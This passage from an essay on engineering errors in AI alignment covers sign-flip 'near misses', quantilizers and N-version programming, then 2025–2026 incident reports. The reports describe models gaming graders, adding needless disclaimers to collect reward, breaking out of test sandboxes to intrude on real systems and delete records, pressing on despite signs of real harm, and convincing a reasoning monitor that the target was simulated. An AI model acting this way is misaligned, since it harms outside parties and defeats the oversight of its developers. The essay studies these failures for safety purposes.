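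That distribution is the hardest thing to supply. If bad actions have a total probability of 1% and a bug gives them all high scores, the top 1% may contain only bad actions, and the guarantee offers no protection. A random list of everything a computer could do would be a poor choice, since nobody knows that most of it is harmless. Records of what people have done are more promising, because people rarely cause catastrophes. But a powerful AI is supposed to propose actions far beyond what people have done, and a system that imitates people closely will seldom do so.

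It is also hard to confirm that the distribution is safe. Testers would again need about three million clean samples to show that the chance of a bad action is below one in a million, and they would have to be able to recognise a bad action. The model of human behaviour and the code that samples from it are also software, so they can contain bugs. A bug that always returned the top-scoring action would turn the quantilizer back into a full optimiser.

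Even so, the quantilizer needs a distribution in which bad actions are rare and a simple sampling step that engineers could plausibly verify. These are easier to provide than a utility function that is nearly right everywhere. The quantilizer is therefore a real improvement for work that a careful person could do reasonably well. It helps much less with tasks that only one plan in a billion would accomplish, which are the main reason to want a very powerful optimiser.

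## Whether a nearly correct goal can be worse than a wrong one

Some writers think an optimiser misled by a bug could do worse than destroy everything people value, and that the danger is greatest when its values are almost right. A system that represents what people care about also contains the information it would need to bring about what they most dread. A *near miss* is an attempt at good values that is almost right, with results worse than if nobody had made it. (In accident reports the phrase means nearly the opposite, an incident in which nobody got hurt.)

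### Getting it almost right

David Althaus explained the idea in 2014, and Brian Tomasik later developed it on his website Reducing Suffering with two examples. In "SignFlip", an AI has a perfect utility function for human values until a cosmic ray reverses its sign. The AI then fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people consider most terrible. The more precisely the programmers described what people value, the worse the result is. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of creatures with severe mental illness. Tomasik expects much less suffering in this case because the AI isn't trying to increase it.

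SignFlip is an implementation error, so it could happen even if the values are specified well. MisconfiguredMinds could be a specification error (a wrong formula for happiness) or an implementation error (a correct definition, but a faulty model of which brains satisfy it). An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the usual example of a wrong goal, has no direct reason to create suffering creatures.

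Tomasik also gives an everyday example. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's computer staff whether an email warning about Podesta's account was real. A staff member replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password immediately. The email came from attackers. The staff member later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", a small error that did harm where gibberish would have done none.

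### The curve and the one in a million

The risk of a near miss is almost zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values and zero if people do it perfectly, but there is some risk in between. Tomasik therefore draws a curve of this risk that rises from zero to a peak and falls back to zero as alignment research progresses. He compares it to the Laffer curve, which relates tax revenue to the tax rate.

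In a toy model, more research also raises the risk of a near miss at first and then lowers it. Let x run from 0 (no research) to 1 (perfect research), and suppose developers aim an AI at human values with probability x and make a serious mistake with probability 1 − x. The chance of a near miss, which requires both, is x(1 − x), and it peaks at 25% when x is one half. If the chance of a mistake falls faster, as (1 − x)², the peak is about 15%, when x is one third. Nobody has measured where the peak is, and Tomasik doesn't claim to know which side of it we are on.

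He also offers a calculation for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Let M be the most suffering anyone could create, and suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of M. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most M/1,000,000. If the sign of its goal flips, it creates M instead. If the probability of a flip is p, the expected suffering is at least pM. Building concern for suffering into the AI therefore does more harm than good if p is greater than one in a million.

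The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the threshold depends on it. The result also assumes that only suffering counts. Someone who thinks the best possible future is as good as the worst is bad, and that the alternative is an empty universe worth nothing, should accept any chance of a sign flip below 50%.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He is also unsure whether near misses are worse than other failures. A paperclip maximiser might run simulations full of suffering because they were useful, and nothing in its goal would stop it. An AI with slightly wrong values might still avoid the worst kinds of agony. He says SignFlip and similar but more realistic errors could be bad enough to outweigh these points even if such errors are very unlikely, but that he doesn't know enough to have firm opinions.

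### A sign error at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report a real sign error in their work at OpenAI. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People compared four continuations and picked the best, a "reward model" learned to predict their choices, and further training adjusted GPT-2 to score well with the reward model. Optimising that score alone produces strings of nonsense, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. The quantity to maximise was

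R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a text, π the probability that the trained model writes it, ρ the probability that the original model would have written it, and β the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They say this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Their account makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole of R. That alone gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards unhappy text and also rewards drifting away from ordinary language. Flipping the penalty a second time restores it and leaves

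−r − β log(π/ρ)

so the model looked for the text with the lowest score that still read naturally. The instructions had told people to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening.

The faulty formula makes the model as good at finding bad text as the correct one makes it at finding good text. The ideal model writes each text with a probability proportional to ρe^(r/β) under the correct formula and to ρe^(−r/β) under the faulty one. Suppose two texts were equally likely before training and score 2 and −2, and β is 1. The correct formula makes the higher-scoring text about 55 times as likely as the other, and the faulty formula makes the lower-scoring text about 55 times as likely.

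The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it finished. They suggest copying Toyota's "Andon cord", which lets a worker stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, anyone rating the texts could have halted the run. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) repeats the account, which led a reader to ask, in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, whether outcomes worse than death are more likely than people had assumed.

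The case shows that skilled researchers can make a sign error in the code that defines a system's objective, and that an instruction meant to keep something out can turn it into the target. It was a near miss by Tomasik's definition, since GPT-2 would have written better continuations without the training. But it's a single case, and nobody has counted how many training runs had no such bug. The model was also too weak to hide what it was doing, and anyone who read its output could see the error. Nobody had tried to prove the code correct, and an attempt to prove it against a specification with the right signs would have failed.

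The harm also required the values to be reversed while everything that made the output coherent still worked. That combination is unusual, but people can produce it on purpose. A company that used machine learning to look for medicines once searched for toxic molecules instead. Within six hours, its software had found one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many candidates that it rated as deadlier.

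### Keeping the worst outcomes out of the design

Yudkowsky proposes a design principle to address this danger in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. A *hyperexistential risk* is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The principle is that no single simple mistake should be able to turn an AI's design into one that could lead to such an outcome.

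His example of a violation is close to the thought experiment about a proved AI. Suppose an early AI contains an exact statement, V, of what people value, but its builders aren't completely sure that it will pursue V. A system that maximises V is very similar to one that maximises −V. Someone trying to extort the AI could also threaten to bring about the minimum of V, which would be the most effective threat. On this view, putting a good value specification in the machine is a reason for caution.

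An obvious patch is to add a harmless worst outcome. The designers set the utility function to U = V + W, where V represents the intended values and W gives an enormous negative score to something trivial, such as a sheet of paper with a particular code written on it. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of U, the AI fills the universe with those sheets of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

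Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would have a reason to remove W. Anyone who made those sheets of paper would do so only because they appear in W, so the AI could prevent them from being made by leaving W out of its successor's utility function. The successor would then have no protection.

The designers could instead choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen occasionally anyway, so that the AI has a reason to keep W. W's weight must be small enough that the AI spends only a little effort on preventing the event, but large enough to outweigh V when the sign is reversed. Even then, the patch works only if the error reverses the whole sum. If it reverses only V, as with the single faulty term in Carey's games, the AI will avoid the harmless event and pursue the terrible one.

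Yudkowsky's deeper solution is to give an early AI no description of what people find worse than death. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved, so it wouldn't need one. Reversing its utility function, or deleting parts and then reversing the rest, would not point it towards outcomes worse than death. If the AI learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". This approach implies that an early AI should not try to learn all human values.

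A single mistake could make a calculator return −34 instead of 34 for 17 + 17, but people don't worry much about that. Yudkowsky accepts that the same attitude is the best people can do about ordinary catastrophes. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, so its designers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Far fewer goals would lead to fates worse than death, because most simple goals would kill everyone instead. Designers can therefore stay well away from the goals that would lead to such fates.

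### Goals for when the main goal fails

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, starts from the same asymmetry and credits Tomasik with the central idea. A very good future depends on getting many things right, including who builds the AI, which values they choose and how they program them. Avoiding the worst futures may be much easier. Gloor recommends "fail-safe" measures, which reduce the suffering an AI causes if efforts to control it fail, and recommends that researchers work first on the problems that lead to the worst near misses.

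One measure is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria. Gloor thinks it would be difficult to agree on the criteria and to make sure the backup takes over when it should. Another measure is a "dummy goal" for early experiments. It should be easy to program, be interesting enough to measure progress with, and lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly becomes very powerful during a test.

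Caspar Oesterheld has worked out the backup idea for an AI with a utility function. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes his proposal, in which the second function should be cautious and focus on preventing the worst outcomes. The designers combine both functions into one, roughly "if the first function passes the test, use it, and otherwise use the second". Switching to the second function is then part of the AI's goal, which may remove its incentive to resist the switch.

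However, the test is also software. If it checks whether the AI's plans score well on the first function, a sign error in that function will make terrible plans pass. The test has to judge the plans by some other standard, which people also have to write correctly. A sign error that comes after the choice between the functions reverses whichever one is in use. The backup then helps only if its own worst outcome is harmless, which is Yudkowsky's principle again. The AI may also prefer one test result to the other and try to influence the test, much as Soares and colleagues' system gained by arranging its own shutdown.

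Work on this has extended to language models. In the talk *Plan B*, Stastny (2025) presented early results on training models that may already have bad goals so that they fail less severely.

### Would a second team catch the mistake?

Tomasik suggests that independent teams could each write the utility function, so that one team's sign error would show up as a disagreement. Engineers have used this idea, called *N-version programming*, since the late 1970s. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the programs' results or takes a vote. How much safety this adds depends on whether the programs fail on different inputs.

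In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests.

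Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all of those tests too. If these two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

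The published counts also show what a second program is worth:

| | Average failures in a million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Two programs both fail, if failures are independent | 0.4 |
| Two programs both fail, as observed | 13 |

A second program made an undetected failure about 54 times rarer, but it would have made one almost 2,000 times rarer if the two programs had failed independently.

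About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch one programmer's slips more easily than shared misconceptions. They stress that they studied one small problem and that their result doesn't show the method is useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accuse the critics of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability.

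A second team would probably expose a mistyped minus sign, because it is unlikely to make the same mistake. But two teams could easily share the misunderstanding of happiness in MisconfiguredMinds. A second team also can't help if the goal is reversed after the two versions have been compared, for instance because the optimiser minimises the score instead of maximising it.

Extra versions have become much cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun using language models to write many programs from one specification. But programs written by a single model seem even more likely to reflect the same misconceptions than programs written by students at two universities.

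### Why such a mistake may be unlikely

A complete sign error is one of the easiest faults to find. Testers can check whether the function scores a thriving city above the same city in flames. A completely reversed function fails this test and every similar one, whereas a thousand checks would probably miss a single bad score among a million options. If only one term is reversed, testers have to ask about that term, but a function with a thousand terms needs only about a thousand questions, which is manageable.

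In an online discussion of the GPT-2 case, one participant argued that developers good enough to build an aligned AI would surely check for such a bug and never leave training unwatched. Another replied that careful developers, automated tests and sanity checks all fail sometimes, and that disasters happen when they fail together. That is true, but not every combination of failures is likely. A sign error present from the start would have to go unnoticed until the system was capable enough to hide it.

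A reversal after the tests, caused by an update or a memory fault, is more worrying. Error-correcting memory corrects most stray bit flips, and developers can repeat the tests after each update. Both measures take few resources, and developers can use them without leaving human values out of the system.

Most faults wouldn't produce a hostile optimiser. Even the OpenAI bug would have produced gibberish if it had flipped only one sign. An error can lead to a fate worse than death only if it reverses or distorts the values while leaving the world model and the planning intact. There are far fewer such errors than errors that break something, though a sign error is among the simplest.

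Leaving values out also has drawbacks. One reader of the Arbital entry objected that an AI which treats death and everything worse as equally bad would have no reason to choose death over something worse, and wouldn't help a severely ill person who begs to die. Another reader doubted that a system could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because a preference is always a comparison. Tomasik points out that an AI without human values won't try to create happiness. Yudkowsky's principle therefore seems sensible for a first system with a limited task, where these losses are small, but much harder to accept as a permanent rule.

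### Safety measures that raise the eventual harm

Near misses are dangerous because of what the goal contains. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, give a different reason why an attempt at safety might make things worse. A climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her means a worse injury. Their argument about AI has four premises:

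1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful an AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject.

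The argument could apply to formal verification, because a proof may prevent small failures that developers would have learned from and give them the confidence to run a stronger system. De Millo and colleagues' "Titanic effect" and Karnofsky's preference for development with feedback are similar ideas.

Much depends on the word "certainly". Suppose that without a safety measure the AI fails early and does 4 units of harm, while with the measure it may fail later and do 10. If the later failure is certain, the measure makes things worse. If its probability is p, the expected harm is 10p, and the measure is worth having whenever p is below 40%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that harm may grow without limit, while safety depends on fallible people and devices and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection. If the later failure would do 1,000 units of harm, p has to be below 0.4%. This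 is a serious reply, but it makes the argument depend on an estimate of how fast reliability can improve compared with how fast harm grows, rather than on a certainty. They also concede that nobody can be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligent AI might ignore people.

The focus on the *first* failure causes another problem, which the paper itself illustrates. A terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger but reduces the total number of deaths. The paper replies that the sequence of AI disasters is less predictable than this, and that apparent safety may attract money and make the final disaster happen sooner. Whether it would is an empirical question that the climbing example can't settle.

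The premise about growing harm is weakest for measures that limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the cliff, which help the climber get higher but also let her slow her fall. They agree that this could be a great idea. A backup goal or a working off switch is more like a handle than like chalk. Cappelen and colleagues also don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because it doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

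A proof can make an AI more powerful only through what developers do with the confidence it gives them. If they run the same system they would have run without the proof, the third premise is false and the argument gives them no reason to forgo the proof.

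## What engineering errors have done in AI systems in use

Karnofsky's argument depends on mistakes staying hidden until it is too late to undo them. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers published detailed accounts of their own engineering mistakes, including how long each one lasted and who found it. These accounts show how mistakes are found when people get feedback, and how long mistakes can last where few people look. They can't show how well proofs work, because nobody had proved any of these systems correct.

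### Bugs in the software that runs Claude

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software and servers around the model. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one version of Claude. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and in the worst hour two days later the fault affected 16% of that version's requests. Another fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

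The remaining fault involved a compiler, and any proof about Anthropic's own code would rely on that compiler being correct. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among the tokens it rates most probable. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether this happened depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

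Anthropic tests changes and releases them to small groups first, but neither step caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which partly hid the damage from the tests. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault caused different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints looked random. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that customers use.

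In spring 2026 users complained again, about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic blamed three changes. One was a new default for how much the model reasons. Another was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction telling the model to write less, which Anthropic withdrew four days later after finding that it made the model's code worse. The deletion bug is an implementation error, while the instruction is closer to a specification error, because the software delivered it correctly and the result was still unwanted.

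Anthropic's tests missed these problems too. According to InfoQ (2026), employees and customers were using different builds of the program, the deletion bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. In an independent analysis of 6,852 session files, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported, but the two largely agree on the symptoms.

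### Old instructions in Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, published antisemitic and other offensive posts. xAI said a code update had brought outdated instructions back into use (quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours.

Willison (2025) reproduces more of the explanation. xAI noticed the posts the next morning and ran experiments to find which lines of the instructions caused them. It identified instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances. The company then removed the outdated code.

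This is only partly an engineering fault. The code had a bug, but somebody had once written those instructions on purpose. xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, before the faulty update. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI's new text instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A developer has an obvious reason to blame a code update rather than its own choices, and outsiders can't easily check which mattered more.

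This was xAI's second such explanation in two months. In May 2025 it had blamed an "unauthorized modification" for other offensive posts and promised additional checks. Senators asked about this in the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), and asked which safety tests xAI completes before it updates Grok.

### Errors in training

Bugs in training can be harder to undo. Much of today's training uses *environments*, which are tasks with an automatic grader. The model tries a task, the grader assigns a reward, and training makes high rewards more likely.

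In February 2026 Anthropic's staff saw that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company restored a copy of the model saved before this behaviour began, losing three days of training, and changed the training environments.

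Another error affected a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Developers read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Anthropic tries not to train on it, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning. But several wrong settings exposed the text to the graders in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error had affected two earlier models. Anthropic had already disclosed a separate error of this kind, which exposed a much smaller share of the reasoning, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document published with that model).

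A simple inspection could have found the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones all look normal is

0.92^100 ≈ 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,000. An inspector would have had to know what to look for, though, and if the error affected only 1 episode in 10,000, the same inspection would find it about 1% of the time.

Formal verification suits this kind of error well. Engineers could require that changing only the reasoning text leaves the reward the same. They can state that requirement without defining human values, and they can test it as well as prove it. It is less clear how much harm the exposure did. Many of the affected tasks involved office work or using a computer, and the graders may have scored only the result. But a grader given reasoning that contained a plan to cheat might well have lowered the score.

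By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the software. It flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could collect by cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

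To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved much less. Because the researchers used only flawed environments, the experiment shows what kind of damage these flaws can cause, but not how much occurs in ordinary training. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has also pointed to its training environments as a source of misbehaviour.

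### Tests left open to the internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests, in which a model tries to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three incidents, models had gained access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic reached two of these organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

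The mistake resembles the wet corridor in the parcel robot's proof. The tests were supposed to be safe because they were sealed off, but nobody had checked that the seal worked. A proof about the rest of the test software would have assumed that it did.

After tests, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records. The three incidents involved 6 runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If reviewers had read a random tenth of all the records, they would have had a 53% chance of missing all six. The July search also missed a group of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR to examine, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records then found no others as serious.

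Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models themselves for interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

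The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The researchers also restarted the original run with clearer signs that the target wasn't simulated. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

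Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed. The incidents required two faults, the open connection and the model's willingness to carry on. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that willingness, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

### How long the faults lasted

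| Fault | How long it lasted | Who noticed | Could people undo it? | Why checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days to the first repair, about six weeks to the last | Users | Yes | Tests too insensitive; no continuous check on live systems |
| Wrong characters in Claude's answers | 8 days | Users, then Anthropic | Yes | No test for unexpected characters |
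| Compiler bug affecting Claude | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model | Users and Anthropic | Yes | An earlier workaround hid it; it appeared only in some set-ups |
| Old instructions in Grok | 16 hours | xAI, the next morning | Yes, but people had read the posts | The checks promised in May did not stop it |
| Claude Code deleting its reasoning | 15 days | Users | Yes | It appeared only in resumed sessions |
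| Flawed rewards for Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days of training discarded | Anthropic | Yes, from a saved copy | Review of environments did not catch the flaws |
| Reasoning text exposed to graders | Training of at least three models | Anthropic | The settings, yes; a trained model only by retraining | New environments outpaced reviews |
| Security tests open to the internet | At least six months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Partly: a model had taken data and deleted records | Nobody confirmed the seal; reviewers read only samples |

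Faults were corrected fastest when they were in public view and slowest when they were in tests, which have no customers to complain. Speed also depends on how obvious the symptom is. People readily notice when a chatbot praises a dictator, but if it occasionally drops a likely word, they may think it has just given a weak answer.

The table is also limited to faults that somebody found and a company chose to describe, so it can't show what share of all faults people notice.

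### When a bug looks like a change of values

According to xAI, a few lines of text caused Grok's posts on 8 July, and removing them fixed the problem. Someone reading the posts might have concluded that xAI had trained Grok to have new values. Similarly, faults in the program around the model led Claude Code users to suspect that Anthropic had made the model itself worse. Anthropic made the opposite mistake in the July incidents, when it first blamed the surrounding software and only later found a problem in the model.

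Finding the right cause matters because the repairs differ. If the fault is in the instructions or the servers, engineers can correct it and the same model works as before. A fault in training changes the model's parameters, and correcting the code afterwards doesn't change them back. The developers then need a saved copy from before the fault began, so they have to know when it began. They knew this in the case of the notes to "the reviewer". If a fault has affected several generations of models, there may be no recent copy without it.

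A proof that the training software computed every reward and adjustment as specified would rule out a sign error like OpenAI's in 2019, and it could rule out the exposed reasoning. It would not rule out the notes to "the reviewer", which could appear even if all the code were correct. Some environments did mention a reviewer, and the model carried a habit that earned rewards there into tasks where it made no sense.

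Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (July 2026), by an engineer who helped to invent a standard method of testing computer chips, gives a clearer, hypothetical example of a medical AI whose training cases were severe whenever a doctor was present. Its designers wanted it to be careful when the illness is serious, but even with a correct reward, it could learn to be careful when a doctor is watching. The two rules differ for a severe case with no doctor in the room. Testers can find the error by trying every combination of illness severity and a doctor's presence or absence.

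The engineer thinks many alignment failures are also ordinary bugs in a specification or in training, which people can find and repair by systematic testing. In the engineer's experience, specification errors ruin projects and kill people more often than other errors do, because nobody thinks of the situation in advance. For example, no one had written down that a robot doing nothing can be dangerous, and a delivery robot once stood still and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to leave a crossing.

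The stated exception is a system that recognises tests and adapts to them. When testers stop finding bugs in an ordinary product, either few bugs remain or the tests have become stale. With a very capable AI, a third explanation is possible: it behaves well only during tests. The engineer suggests testing earlier saved versions too, since deception should develop gradually and be easier to catch when half-formed. This is sensible, but it fails if the ability to deceive appears between two saved versions or if its early signs look like ordinary bugs.

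A fault that the engineer counts as bug-like can still defeat a check. One such fault is motivated reasoning, in which a system sincerely talks itself into the convenient conclusion. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Mythos 5 and later tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event. The monitor missed the incident because the model's reasoning convinced it, too, that the target was simulated. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight. Its newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

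### Repeated errors and successful repairs

Wei Dai and Karnofsky could point to how often these developers repeated their errors. Anthropic exposed reasoning text to graders after finding an earlier error of the same kind, and its tests missed faults in Claude Code seven months after it had promised better tests. Grok again posted offensive material less than two months after xAI had promised new checks. These companies employ skilled engineers and had strong commercial reasons to avoid such errors. Exposing the reasoning text is a particular problem for anyone who relies on feedback to correct errors, because it damaged one of the tools developers use to notice other mistakes.

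Those who favour correctable systems can point out that people found these faults and repaired most of them, by withdrawing an update, restoring a saved copy or closing a connection. None of these repairs required anyone to have foreseen the fault. This counts against treating every engineering error as fatal, and in favour of the gradual development that Karnofsky preferred. It is weaker evidence about a system that could resist repair, since none of these models tried to stop its developers from changing it.

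These cases give less support to the argument for proof. A proof might have caught the exposed reasoning and perhaps the repeated deletions, but the open connection and the compiler bug came from false assumptions about what lay outside the program. Such assumptions also cause many of the faults in verified software.

Developers are now trying to shorten the delay. According to Fortune, OpenAI has introduced monitoring that should alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the system automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. That would be much shorter than six months, but the half hour begins only when the software detects something, and a response within it can prevent the damage only if the damage takes longer to occur.
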